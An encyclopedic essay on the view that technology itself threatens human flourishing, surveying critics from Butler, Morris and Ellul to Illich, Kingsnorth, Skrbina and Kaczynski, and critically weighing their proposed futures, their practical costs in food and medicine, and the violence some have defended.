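# Technology itself as the threat to human flourishing: value-first visions of the future

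## What does it mean to say that technology itself is the threat?

Some philosophers, theologians and essayists hold that technology as such is the main danger to human flourishing, and that it would remain so even if every machine worked as its makers intended and nobody used one to commit a crime. Most critics of technology object to something narrower, such as a weapon, a polluting factory or an app that sells its users' data. Flourishing here means a human life going well as a whole, including relationships, meaning, character and health as well as pleasure and income. The broader claim has no settled name, but it can fairly be called "the technology-as-threat view".

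Two better-known outlooks are related to the view that technology itself is the threat. Techno-optimism is the view that technology has made the good outweigh the bad and can continue to do so. AI safety is the research and policy effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and someone can work on it while being optimistic about nearly every other technology.

### Four complaints that sound alike

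The technology-as-threat view is easy to mistake for a more ordinary complaint. L. M. Sacasas, an American critic of technology, distinguished several such complaints in *The Tech Backlash We Really Need*, a 2018 essay in the journal The New Atlantis. The scandals he was writing about include an example of each.

1. Technology is dangerous when people misuse it. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of some 87 million Facebook users under false pretences, in order to aim political advertisements at them.
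2. Technology is dangerous when it fails. In March 2018 Uber and Tesla faced public criticism over fatal accidents involving their autonomous vehicles.
3. Technology is dangerous when the wrong people own it. Companies that live on advertising need attention, and Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, gave its early motivation as "How do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible?"
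4. Technology is dangerous as such. Suppose Facebook leaked nothing, carried no propaganda and had no reason to hook anybody. A good deal of public argument would still run through it, and Sacasas would still want to know what kind of argument such a place encourages, and what sort of citizen comes out of years of using it.

One way to tell these apart is to ask what would fix each one. Courts can punish a data thief, engineers can fix a car, and a legislature can regulate a company or break it up. None of these remedies helps if the harm comes from a product that people use "well and as intended", which is the case Sacasas thinks matters most. He suspects that scandals even distract people from this harm, because a crash or a leak makes them notice only briefly how much they depend on a system before they demand repairs and go on depending on it.

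A person can believe all four claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support another. Cambridge Analytica's conduct shows that a social network can be dangerous when people misuse it, but not whether the network would be bad for people even if nobody misused it.

### What "technology" refers to

The word is slippery too, and what follows from "technology is the threat" depends heavily on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

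In the narrowest sense, technology is a collection of devices. Philosophers call these artifacts, meaning things that people make on purpose and that have a function, such as bridges, cars and hammers. On this definition, the view that technology itself is the threat looks hard to believe, because spectacles and sea walls are technology too. The sensible conclusion would be to keep some devices and ban others.

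The French sociologist Jacques Ellul instead saw the threat in "technique", which he defined, in a passage that *Ellul and Technique* reproduces, as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Technique includes machines, but also a bureaucracy that uses only paper and rubber stamps, or a call centre's script. Sacasas finds it in the congressional hearings of 2018, where members asked how Cambridge Analytica had got hold of the data and hardly anyone asked whether politics ought to rely on that kind of data at all. Someone who thinks technique is the danger would want to change the habit of treating efficiency as the deciding reason on every question, and would not expect much from throwing away a phone.

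Technology can also mean the process of research, investment and competition that produces new devices whether or not anyone asked for them. People who see this process as the threat worry about its speed and direction, even if no single product is at fault, so they naturally conclude that it should be slowed, steered or stopped. Some writers add technological determinism, the claim that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how societies change. If they are right, steering the process may be impossible, which makes the threat worse and makes it harder to recommend a response.

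A lot of arguments on this subject stay unresolved because the two sides mean different things by "technology". A critic complains that technology has weakened village life, and an optimist replies that it gave us antibiotics. Both could be right, because the critic is talking about a way of organising society and the optimist is talking about a drug.

### Is a tool ever good or bad in itself?

A common-sense objection to blaming technology as such is the neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves and that only their use is open to moral judgement. The simplest argument for it is that someone can use the same knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one, so the good or bad must lie in what the person does with it. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* opens with this example. Wayne Iba (2014), in *All Technology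 is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, accepts that much of what people have done with technology is bad and concludes that critics should direct their criticism at the people.

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, as Miller notes, though it remains a platitude among the public and developers. Its most careful defender is the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who argues that talk of values "in" an artifact means little unless someone can see them there, and that no one can. His test case is a famous story, disputed by historians, that the New York planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Pitt imagines a blueprint of one of these overpasses and asks where on it the racism is. The blueprint gives one number for the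 clearance and another for the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no reason to call one a moral value and the other just a number.

Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, replies that Pitt's description of the object leaves out what it is. An overpass is more than its bricks and measurements, because calling something an overpass already mentions what people built it to do, and investigators can discover what an object is for. Some purposes involve a value. It is difficult, for example, to say what a sea dike does without mentioning safety. Miller offers a similar test: an object embodies a value if its function carries that value, if it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. A bar across a park bench that keeps homeless people from lying down would seem to pass.

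These replies look sound, but they give no reason to fear technology in general. Heyndels examines the thesis that artifacts *cannot* embody values, and a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it, but most technology could still be harmless or good. Protective dikes and hostile benches only give a reason to judge devices one by one.

*Technology Is Not Neutral* (2018), a post by Sacasas on the blog The Frailest Thing, raises a related doubt about journalists who have recently begun to say that technology is not neutral. They usually mean that algorithms repeat their programmers' prejudices or that platforms are built to be compulsive. Sacasas suggests that one could even count these as cases of neutrality. On that reading, the fault lies with the technology's designers, much as it lies with the man who holds the knife.

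A more promising argument, from the philosopher David Morrow, doesn't rely on hidden values. John Danaher discussed it in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. New technologies make some options cheaper and more readily available, so more people choose them. This makes certain collective problems and errors of choice more likely, whatever the designer intended. The argument holds even if Pitt is right about blueprints.

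Other critics appeal to experience. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek says that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller, who sides with Verbeek, admits that the M-16 he carried for about three years of military service felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. So how a tool feels to one person is weak evidence about the tool.

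### Starting from the good life

Writers who see technology itself as the threat tend to start from an account of the good human life and ask whether each technology belongs in it at all. This approach can be called value-first. They ask how to make a technology safe only later, if at all. Public debate, by contrast, usually takes a technology as given once it arrives, then asks how to make it safe, fair or private.

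*From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, an essay by Alan Jacobs in The New Atlantis, cites verse 80 of the *Tao Te Ching*, which describes a village that has boats, carriages, weapons, and tools that speed up work ten or a hundred times. The villagers leave these things unused but don't destroy them. They like their food and their homes. They already know how they want to live, and the tools wouldn't improve their lives.

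Sacasas's criticism of the Center for Humane Technology shows how seeing technology itself as the threat differs from ordinary reform. Tristan Harris, a former Silicon Valley insider, helped set up the Center to "realign technology with humanity's best interests". Sacasas thinks its work is useful, but objects that it accepts the existing arrangement and adjusts it, and that it relies on a shared idea of human flourishing that may not exist.

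That last point is also a problem for his own side. Liberal democracies, at least officially, decline to choose among competing ideas of the good life, and Sacasas believes that modern technology has grown unchecked in the absence of such a choice. He may be right, but a critic who wants society to choose has to say whose idea it should adopt and what happens to the people who prefer another. Designers who only want fewer car crashes face this problem far less, because nearly everyone wants the same thing.

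### How much to refuse

The essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has three pictures that roughly show where people stand on technology. He published it a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto". The anti-technology picture shows safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while the accelerationist picture shows danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin's own picture shows danger behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and he uses it to argue for speeding up defensive technologies in particular.

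The map is fair to optimists but a little unfair to their opponents, because it suggests that anyone who fears technology must think the past was safe. Buterin has a strong reply to people who do think that. He can point to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, where even the world wars are dips in an enormous rise. But a value-first critic can accept the whole chart and still claim that a longer life may be worse in ways the chart does not measure.

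Buterin himself asks a question of this type. After setting out the fear that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, a standard concern of AI safety, he asks whether people would want to live in a world with superintelligent AI even if they survived. He considers Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort while artificial Minds run everything. He dislikes that world because the humans seem to him to be pets, even though the machines are kind and nothing has malfunctioned.

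Critics of technology also disagree widely about how much of it to refuse. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth is at the extreme end. In lines that Jacobs quotes, he holds that any action that hinders the industrial economy is ethical so long as it does not harm life. The farmer and essayist Wendell Berry argues that human and earthly limits, properly understood, lead to fuller relationships and better work, and that people should therefore resist the wish to live without limits.

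Other critics favor adopting technology selectively. Jacobs groups Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Albert Borgmann under a "Standard Critique of Technology". They argue that humans are tool users by nature and that it would be silly to shun tools, but that people should choose tools that serve a good life, such as a table that a family gathers round or a musical instrument that somebody plays well, over tools that manipulate their users. Jacobs calls this critique correct but says it has not even slowed the trend it describes.

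Finally, some people criticise technology without wanting to reject any of it. An epigraph in *Toward a Constructive Technology Criticism* (Watson, 2016) compares this work to literary criticism. The comparison is a good one, because reviewing novels doesn't imply wanting to abolish them.

Of these, only Kingsnorth comes close to opposing industrial technology outright. Berry and the selective adopters are better read as opposing technique, or the headlong process of development, while keeping many devices. A critic like Watson need not see technology itself as the threat in any sense.

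### What the Luddites wanted

In May 2026, US senator Chris Murphy told the graduating class at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency. He said technology companies keep cutting the time that everything takes, and don't design their products to make anyone happier. Then he assured his audience that he was not a Luddite. In a July commentary for Salon, Andi Zeisler took this disclaimer as a sign of how well a very long smear campaign against the Luddites had worked, and she is mostly right about the history.

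The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mainly in the English Midlands and North, who wrecked machinery between March 1811 and April 1817. They acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, argues that they were not hostile to all technology. In Nottinghamshire they objected to employers who used wide knitting frames to make cheap, shoddy stocking material and who hired workers without the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Wages were falling, war had closed export markets, and food was expensive.

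Their choice of what to break and what to spare fits this account. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters in the village of Arnold began, in early 1811, by removing the jack-wires from frames without breaking anything. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages", to be returned when employers paid fair prices and stopped hiring untrained workers. A crowd destroyed frames only when that failed, breaking about 60 by one report on the night of 11 March. That November, at Bulwell, attackers destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house but left the standard ones alone. The Nottingham machines were not new either. According to EBSCO, their design was Elizabethan.

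Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, gave machine breaking its best-known description, "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked in scattered cottages could not easily sustain a strike, but by breaking an employer's frames they could stop him from carrying on without them. Selective machine breaking also had precedents. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and smashed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

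Some Luddites did oppose the machines themselves. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked shearing frames because the frames did the croppers' job. Hobsbawm treats hostility to labour-saving machines as real, though surprisingly weak in practice. He says the workers were defending their employment and a customary standard of life that included freedom and dignity as well as wages. So the Luddites' quarrel was mostly with owners, and they judged the owners' machines by a way of life they already had and wanted to keep.

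The case against the machine itself came from writers, mostly in what the philosopher Carl Mitcham calls "humanities" philosophy of technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that he distinguishes this from "engineering" philosophy of technology. An early example is Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagines a country that has destroyed its machines. In the twentieth century, Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology leads people to see forests, and eventually one another, as stock waiting for use. Ellul described the technological society in the 1950s, and in 1964 the American historian Lewis Mumford called its comforts a "magnificent bribe". Illich, Franklin, Borgmann and Neil Postman developed the critique in detail from the 1970s on, while Berry wrote from his farm in Kentucky. Kingsnorth is the latest to reach a large audience.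 His *Against the Machine* (2025) made the New York Times bestseller list, and The Spectator traces its ideas to Ellul, Berry and the French philosopher Simone Weil.

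## What futures do people who hold this view want?

People who see technology itself as the threat want different futures. Some would keep power machinery for dull jobs, and a few would give up farming. The easiest way to compare their visions is to ask what people would keep, what they would lose, who would decide, and how the change would happen.

### A country that destroyed its machines

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* grew out of his 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines", which he recalled in a later preface as the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator visits a country where a learned treatise has persuaded people to destroy their machines, and he translates it for his readers.

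The treatise in *Erewhon* argues from evolution. Consciousness was once new on earth, so another new kind of mind could appear. Machines have little consciousness now, but a mollusc doesn't have much either, and machines are changing far faster than animals. The writer is frightened by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", though he fears none of the machines he can see and admits that the advanced ones he wants to destroy are harmless.

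Some of the treatise writer's countrymen expect to live happily as the machines' domestic animals, well fed and kindly treated, after a change too gradual to provoke a fight. He replies in *The Machines*, the treatise's last chapter, that he has nothing in common with people who argue this way. He can't bear the loss of rank, and says he would lose all self-respect if he learned that even one remote ancestor had not been human. This is odd from someone who has been arguing from evolution, and it is a good reason not to read the treatise as Butler's own programme. Sci Phi Journal describes the novel as a satire on Victorian morals, though the novel also gave Frank Herbert the name for the "Butlerian Jihad" in *Dune*, a crusade against thinking machines.

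The Erewhonians agreed to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They chose that figure after years of arguing over the mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked, and set the limit just far enough back to include it. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country. Everyone can tell what a cut-off date forbids, but the date has little to do with whether a device is dangerous.

### Machines for the dull work

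In *News from Nowhere* (1890), the English designer and socialist William Morris imagined a gentler move away from machines. His narrator visits a future England that has become a society of equals after a civil war. An old antiquary tells him that handicraft came back slowly because people wanted to do it, even though machines could have done almost all the necessary work. The rich had once supposed that automatic machinery would do the drudgery while more intelligent people devoted themselves to art and science. The antiquary thinks this ignored the wish for equality, and that "only slaves and slaveholders" could live entirely by setting machines going.

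The people in Morris's novel still use machines for work that is irksome to do by hand. Neighbours settle local questions at meetings, such as whether to replace an ugly iron bridge with a stone one. The countryside is fairly well populated, and nearly everyone there, including the scholars, helps with farm work at times. The novel presents an attractive picture of a society that puts pleasure in work first, but it doesn't test whether people on low wages could afford hand-made goods. Morris also blamed factory owners at least as much as their machines.

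Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, made a similar argument in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). In *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, Dee (2026) is impatient with most writing against technology but makes an exception for Illich's principle that tools should extend what people can do rather than replace it. Illich liked the telephone because anyone with a coin could call whomever they chose and say what they liked. He wanted citizens to limit how large and powerful tools could become, but not to abolish industry, because he thought that past a certain point people end up serving their tools. He expected citizens to set these limits once a crisis had destroyed their trust in existing institutions. The American historian Theodore Roszak, who counted himself a neo-Luddite, similarly wrote in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that a benign invention will end up harming its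 makers if they build it on too big a scale.

### Kingsnorth's small places

In *Against the Machine* (2025), Paul Kingsnorth, who described his conversion to Orthodox Christianity in 2021, advocates a life lived among a people, in one place, with prayer and inherited customs. He calls this "reactionary radicalism", a phrase he borrowed from the sociologist Craig Calhoun. *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* (Cocker, 2026) sums up his practical advice as staying at home. Households and congregations would withdraw from the Machine as far as they could, and Kingsnorth offers no programme for governments.

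It is much harder to say what they would be withdrawing from. In *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* (The New Atlantis, 2026), Charles Carman finds that the book defines the Machine in too many ways. In the book, it is a tendency within people towards power and control, an economy, a new god, the growth of cities, and something already under way in ancient Egypt and the Garden of Eden. Augustine and Aquinas are said to have contributed to it. If ambition and a desire for control are signs of the Machine, Carman asks, who isn't part of it? He finds some of the book's grand claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect".

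The most serious charge against Kingsnorth is that his framework doesn't sort one tool from another, which people who start from an idea of the good life still have to do. Carman can't tell whether Kingsnorth would count Boolean logic as Machine thinking. Kingsnorth draws support from Iain McGilchrist, who writes about the two halves of the brain, but McGilchrist praises science and reason and says people would be fools to abandon what analytical thinking has given them. Dee complains that the framework cannot distinguish a cochlear implant, which lets deaf people perceive sound, from a Neuralink brain chip. Cocker points out that Kingsnorth approves of wood fires and disapproves of heat pumps, and doubts that the details of modern life will fit any scheme with only two sides.

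Tyson, in *Book Review*, reads Kingsnorth more sympathetically, taking him to mean that technological powers are fallen, in the Christian sense, and not that they are wrong in themselves. Humans make tools by nature and can't stop. On this reading, the breadth of Kingsnorth's criticism is less of a problem, because if all technology is fallen, it makes sense to criticize all of it. But the reading doesn't much help people decide whether to use a particular technology, such as a heat pump.

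Carman doesn't dismiss the book. He compares the harm to a slow poisoning that can be proved only once the victim is dead, and suggests that people may need to act before they can satisfactorily explain what is causing it. That is true of some dangers, but the same argument could support any vague alarm, and Cocker points out that Kingsnorth's authorities include Oswald Spengler, who announced the decline of the West in 1918. Dee suspects that opposition to technology has become a product, with $30,000 speaking fees. That is a fair criticism of the conference circuit, but it isn't evidence about whether Kingsnorth is right.

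### Back to 1200, by treaty

David Skrbina, an American philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, proposed taking about a hundred years to return technology to roughly the level of the year 1200. He made the proposal in a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He called the period the early Renaissance, though most historians would call it the Middle Ages. People would keep farming, simple metal tools and handwritten books. Skrbina pointed to ancient Athens as proof that a high culture needs little more, and Hsu replied that Athens had slaves. *Creative Reconstruction of the Technological Society* also recommends "a slow but steady retraction of modern technology", as a way to keep what is valuable in life.

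Skrbina wants something like a global consensus, with countries checking one another's progress and penalising cheats, as they do in nuclear disarmament. He expects nobody to agree to this until a technological catastrophe frightens them. He also said the public shouldn't be surveyed on the question, because most people see technology's benefits and miss its harms. That view is hard to reconcile with his hope for a consensus, since a retreat in which everyone gives up printing and anaesthetics would need more consent than almost any policy in history, and he doesn't expect people to see the need for it.

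Hsu and his co-host pressed Skrbina on enforcement. Countries that now try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have large arsenals and satellites of their own. If they gave these up, a small group that remembered how to build missiles could threaten everyone. Skrbina answered that countries could retreat in verified steps and protect themselves by law in the meantime. That might work for the early steps, but near the end the inspectors would need the equipment they were supposed to be abolishing.

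### An end to industrial society

Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who became known as the Unabomber, wanted the system to collapse, and the sooner the better. Skrbina exchanged more than a hundred letters with him and wrote the introduction to his collected writings. Skrbina (2015), in *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, reduces Kaczynski's case to four steps:

1. Humans evolved in primitive conditions, with little technology.
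2. Modern society is radically different and puts them under unprecedented stress.
3. The situation will get much worse, and people will either conform to technology's demands or be crushed.
4. No reform can prevent this.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, because someone could accept the other three and conclude that society needs very large reforms. Hsu also noticed that Kaczynski conflates two fears, that technology might make people miserable and that it might destroy humanity, though either could happen without the other.

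Kaczynski wanted to abolish only the technology that depends on large organisations. In the part of his manifesto headed *Two Kinds Of Technology*, he separates it from small-scale technology, which a village can maintain by itself. He thought that large-scale technology, once lost, would stay gone for a long time, because people need tools to make tools to make tools, and because enthusiasm for progress is peculiar to modern societies. He observed that only Europe, of the four advanced civilisations of the late Middle Ages, began to advance rapidly. But Europe alone was enough to produce industrial society, and survivors of an industrial collapse would already know that industry is possible, which medieval Europeans did not.

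John Zerzan is an anarcho-primitivist, an anarchist who takes the life of hunter-gatherers as his model and regards even farming as a mistake. In Vice's interview with him, *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, he argues that technology nearly always created the problem it is now supposed to solve, and that calling it a neutral tool hides what it is for.

Primitivists do have some evidence. As Hsu mentioned to Skrbina, people became shorter and their teeth got worse when they first took up farming. But Ran Prieur warns in *Beyond Civilized and Primitive* (2008) that so little is known about prehistory that anyone can project an ideology onto it. He also distrusts the popular argument that, because people foraged for 99 per cent of the human past, foraging must be the natural condition to which they will return. That figure doesn't show how well they lived.

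### Who would decide

The visions differ as much over who has authority as over which tools survive.

| Vision | What people keep | What goes | Who decides | How they get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erewhon | Anything older than 271 years | All later inventions | The country's rival parties | Mass destruction, then civil wars |
| Morris's England | Handicraft, and machines for irksome work | Factory labour and shoddy goods | Neighbours at local meetings | A socialist revolution, then a slow change in taste |
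| Illich's convivial society | Tools people can use for their own purposes, and some industry | Tools above agreed limits | Citizens, through politics | Legal limits, probably after a crisis |
| Kingsnorth's communities | Land, hearth, worship and custom | As much of "the Machine" as people can shed | Households and congregations | Withdrawal |
| Skrbina's retreat | Farming, simple metal tools, handwritten books | Most inventions since about 1200 | A rough global consensus | Verified steps over a century, probably after a catastrophe |
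| Kaczynski's revolution | Tools a village can maintain alone | The industrial system | Revolutionaries | Collapse, as soon as possible |
| Zerzan's primitivism | Foraging and simple hand tools | Farming and everything built on it | No authority at all | People abandon civilisation, with no timetable |

Only Morris and Illich describe a way for ordinary people to keep deciding about particular tools, and to change their minds. Kingsnorth leaves the choice to each household, so his neighbours can ignore him. The others' visions require a single decision that binds everyone, including people who are alive only because of the technology.

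### Food and medicine

The Erewhonian treatise *The Machines* warned that people had multiplied because they relied on steam, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without adding any food.

Fertiliser has since made the problem much worse. Crops need nitrogen, and most can't take it from the air. Shortly before the First World War, German chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. The hydrogen usually comes from natural gas. By a widely cited estimate, fertiliser made this way feeds roughly half of humanity.

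That estimate depends on how people farm and eat now, so it isn't a fixed limit. They could eat less meat, waste less food, and plant more beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that capture nitrogen. But a society that gave up industry as a whole would lose the fertiliser and also the tractors, pumps and ships that the rest of the harvest relies on.

The societies Morris and Illich wanted could feed today's population if they made an exception for factory-made ammonia fertilizer. Morris wrote about twenty years before the process for making it existed, when the world had perhaps a fifth as many people. His rule about irksome work would still allow it, provided that someone agreed to run the plant. Illich would have more trouble accepting it, since an enormous factory that only specialists understand is close to what he wanted to limit.

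Kingsnorth's communities would work only while they remain a minority. Thousands of villages could live as he suggests because other people would keep making fertiliser, vaccines and steel. If everyone lived this way, many people would go hungry.

Skrbina's own figures imply that his retreat from technology would require a huge fall in population. He told Hsu that about 400 million people were alive in 1200, against nearly 8 billion at the time of the interview. To fall from 8 billion to 400 million in a century, world population would have to shrink by about 3 per cent every year. Women everywhere would need to have roughly one child or fewer, starting almost at once, or a great many people would have to die early. A society that retreated could support more than 400 million, since it could keep its knowledge of crops and germs, and farmers outside the Americas had no potatoes or maize in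 1200. But the world had only about a billion people in 1800, when both crops were widely planted. Skrbina calls his plan "relatively humane", but it could be only if births fell before the technology was given up.

A rapid collapse of the kind Kaczynski wanted would starve billions of people. Zerzan's world without farming would support fewer people than would survive that collapse, since the usual estimates put the human population before farming at a few million.

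Medicine would be a little easier to preserve, because some of its greatest successes need hardly any industry. Dee notes that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The first vaccinators needed only cowpox and a blade, and boiling water and washing hands require even less. But people with type 1 diabetes need manufactured insulin to live, and antibiotics need factories too. Hsu asked whether people would really be happier if their child died of whooping cough at five. Skrbina called the overall balance an open question and answered that technological society itself produces many modern illnesses, but this doesn't address the loss Hsu described. A strict cut-off at 1200 would also narrowly exclude spectacles, which appeared in Italy late in the thirteenth century.

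### Violence

Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop, Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, who worked for a forestry association. Skrbina described the victims to Hsu as "leading figures in technology", which is not true of Scrutton. Kaczynski got newspapers to publish his manifesto in 1995 and was arrested the following year. He died in prison in 2023 while serving a life sentence.

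In his manifesto, Kaczynski called for a revolution against the industrial system and left open whether it would be violent. He also explained that he had killed people to get his message before the public. This makes it hard to believe Skrbina, who insists that Kaczynski never advocated violence in his writings and that his crimes are separate from his ideas.

Skrbina calls Kaczynski's killings deplorable but partly excuses them. He compares them with an American helicopter attack in Afghanistan in 2013 that killed five people, three of them children according to local officials, and asks why an institution may kill when an individual may not. He adds that nothing could be gained from the Afghan deaths, whereas Kaczynski's actions forced the problem of technology into public view. The comparison may well show that people are inconsistent in their outrage, but it doesn't give anyone a reason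 to excuse murder because it brings publicity.

Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin, whose 2013 essay in The American Reader provoked this reply, rejected both the crimes and the cause, and attributed the attacks to "torturous logic and naked personal resentment". Skrbina objects that this attacks the man without addressing his argument. He is right that a murderer can have a valid argument, but this one fails whatever the murderer's psychology. When Hsu asked whether some civilian deaths might be defensible, Skrbina said there was a utilitarian case for losing 100,000 people to save 8 billion, though he had not made it himself. But a quick end to industrial society would kill the billions who depend on fertiliser, not 100,000 people, to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened. Kingsnorth's rule that resistance must not harm life excludes both the bombings and this mass starvation.

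In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to *Nova pobuna protiv strojeva*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. The article does not identify the attacker or report a motive, so the attack is not evidence that the view that technology itself is a threat moves people to violence. The attacker might equally have hated the company, feared AI in particular, or had a private grievance.

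There is a little more evidence from Indianapolis, where a city councillor reported that someone had shot at his house after he received a threatening message reading "No Data Centers". But the message was only about data centres, and people object to those over noise, water and electricity without opposing technology itself. In Festus, Missouri, voters who disliked a large data-centre project used the next election to vote against the councillors who had supported it.

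## How could technology do harm when nobody misuses it?

Theodore Kaczynski's claim that no reform could save industrial society was not original. He had closely read Jacques Ellul, who had already argued that technology follows its own course, whatever its makers and users intend. If Ellul was right, technology can do harm even when nobody misuses it, because sensible people who each choose the better method can end up in a society that none of them would have chosen.

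### Ellul's four features

Ellul's "technique" covers efficient methods of every kind, not only machines. In his fuller definition on the P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* page, these methods have absolute efficiency only "for a given stage of development". People will therefore drop the best current method when a better one comes along.

Ellul (1964) attributes several features to modern technique in *The Technological Society*, the American edition of a book he published in French in 1954. His argument depends mostly on four of them.

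1. **Automatic choice.** When one method measurably beats the others, people adopt it, and there is little left for them to decide.
2. **Self-augmentation.** Methods combine to produce new methods, and the problems they cause call for still more.
3. **Universality.** Technique spreads to every country and into activities that nobody used to think of as technical.
4. **Autonomy.** People go on making moral judgements about methods, but these judgements no longer determine which methods they use.

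Ellul argues that before the eighteenth century, techniques were local, spread slowly, and were only one of many parts of a civilisation. New England families who held a "bee", a day of shared work, came largely for the company. Medieval people judged a room's comfort by its space and proportions and did not mind if it was badly heated. Ellul took this last claim from the historian Sigfried Giedion, and it is open to doubt.

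### A hospital without villains

Suppose that everyone who works in a certain hospital is competent and kind.

In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals once staff began using a nineteen-item safety checklist. A surgeon who finds checklists demeaning can say very little against that result, so the choice is automatic, and most patients would be glad of it.

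The hospital then has to record who completed the checklist. Once it keeps electronic records, managers can compare wards and surgeons and set targets for them. Doctors spend so long filling in the records that some hospitals hire scribes to type for them. In a later work reproduced in *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul described techniques as so closely linked that changing one affects all the others. A hospital that wanted to abandon its record system would find that the pharmacy, the laboratory and the billing office all depended on it.

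Hospital methods also spread. In the 1970s, researchers at Yale worked out how to sort patients into groups whose members cost roughly the same to treat. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, began paying hospitals according to these groups in 1983, and countries including Australia and Germany adopted their own versions. Within hospitals, methods also reach people who never thought of their work as technical, such as chaplains, some of whom now log their visits in the electronic record.

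A nurse wants to sit for an hour with a dying man who has no family. Nobody in the hospital thinks this is worthless, but the hour has no billing code and would delay several tasks that have one. A manager who wants to protect it has a good moral reason, but that reason won't count by itself. She will probably have to turn it into a technical one by arguing that the hour is an efficient way to improve patient satisfaction scores.

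The technology in this hospital makes patients more likely to survive an operation, but it also makes dying patients more likely to die alone, even though nobody has misused it.

The example supports Ellul's account of how the loss happens better than it supports his claim that people can't prevent it. Cicely Saunders opened St Christopher's Hospice in London in 1967 because she thought hospitals were failing the dying, and hospices have since spread widely. Ellul could reply that hospices soon became subject to technique too, since Medicare pays for hospice care only after doctors certify that a patient probably has six months or less to live. He would be right about the paperwork, but hospice patients still have someone at the bedside.

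### Heidegger's river

Martin Heidegger thought the trouble began with the way things appear to people, before anyone chose a method. His 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology* compares an old wooden bridge over the Rhine with a hydroelectric plant. The bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, while the plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger called things seen in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for use, and he called the outlook that makes everything appear as stock "enframing". He thought that even visitors who come to admire the Rhine find a river that the holiday industry provides for them.

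Heidegger thought that enframing, the outlook that treats things as resources, extends to people. As evidence, he cited talk of human resources and of the supply of patients for a clinic. A hospital manager needs to know how many beds will be free by noon, and it isn't cruel of her to ask. The harm comes if she can no longer think of patients as anything but occupants of beds. Heidegger thought people were unlikely to notice such a change in themselves, because enframing feels like simply seeing what is there.

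Heidegger's description of people seeing everything as stock is recognisable from a bad day at work, but it is much harder to accept as a description of a whole age. A manager goes home and doesn't see her son as stock. People who get their electricity from dams also campaign to save rivers. A follower of Heidegger can call these cases remnants of an older outlook, but then it is unclear what could count as evidence against Heidegger's view. His advice was milder than his diagnosis. In a 1955 speech, he recommended using technical devices while staying free enough to let go of them.

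### When the means pick the ends

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave a more testable account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to fit the means they already have. A school's staff might set out to educate children, buy tests that measure some kinds of reading and arithmetic, and gradually come to define a good education as a good score. A space agency that has built rockets to reach the moon will look for somewhere else to send them.

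Ellul had noticed the same thing and explained why attempts to make technology serve human ends again tend to fail. Planners look for a purpose they can measure, because technical procedures require one, so they leave out whatever is hard to measure, which can easily include the nurse's hour with the dying man.

Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* also claimed that some technologies suit a particular kind of government. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe summarised the example of nuclear power, which needs central control and strong security, while wind and solar power allow local control. The link can only be a tendency, since France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and is still a democracy.

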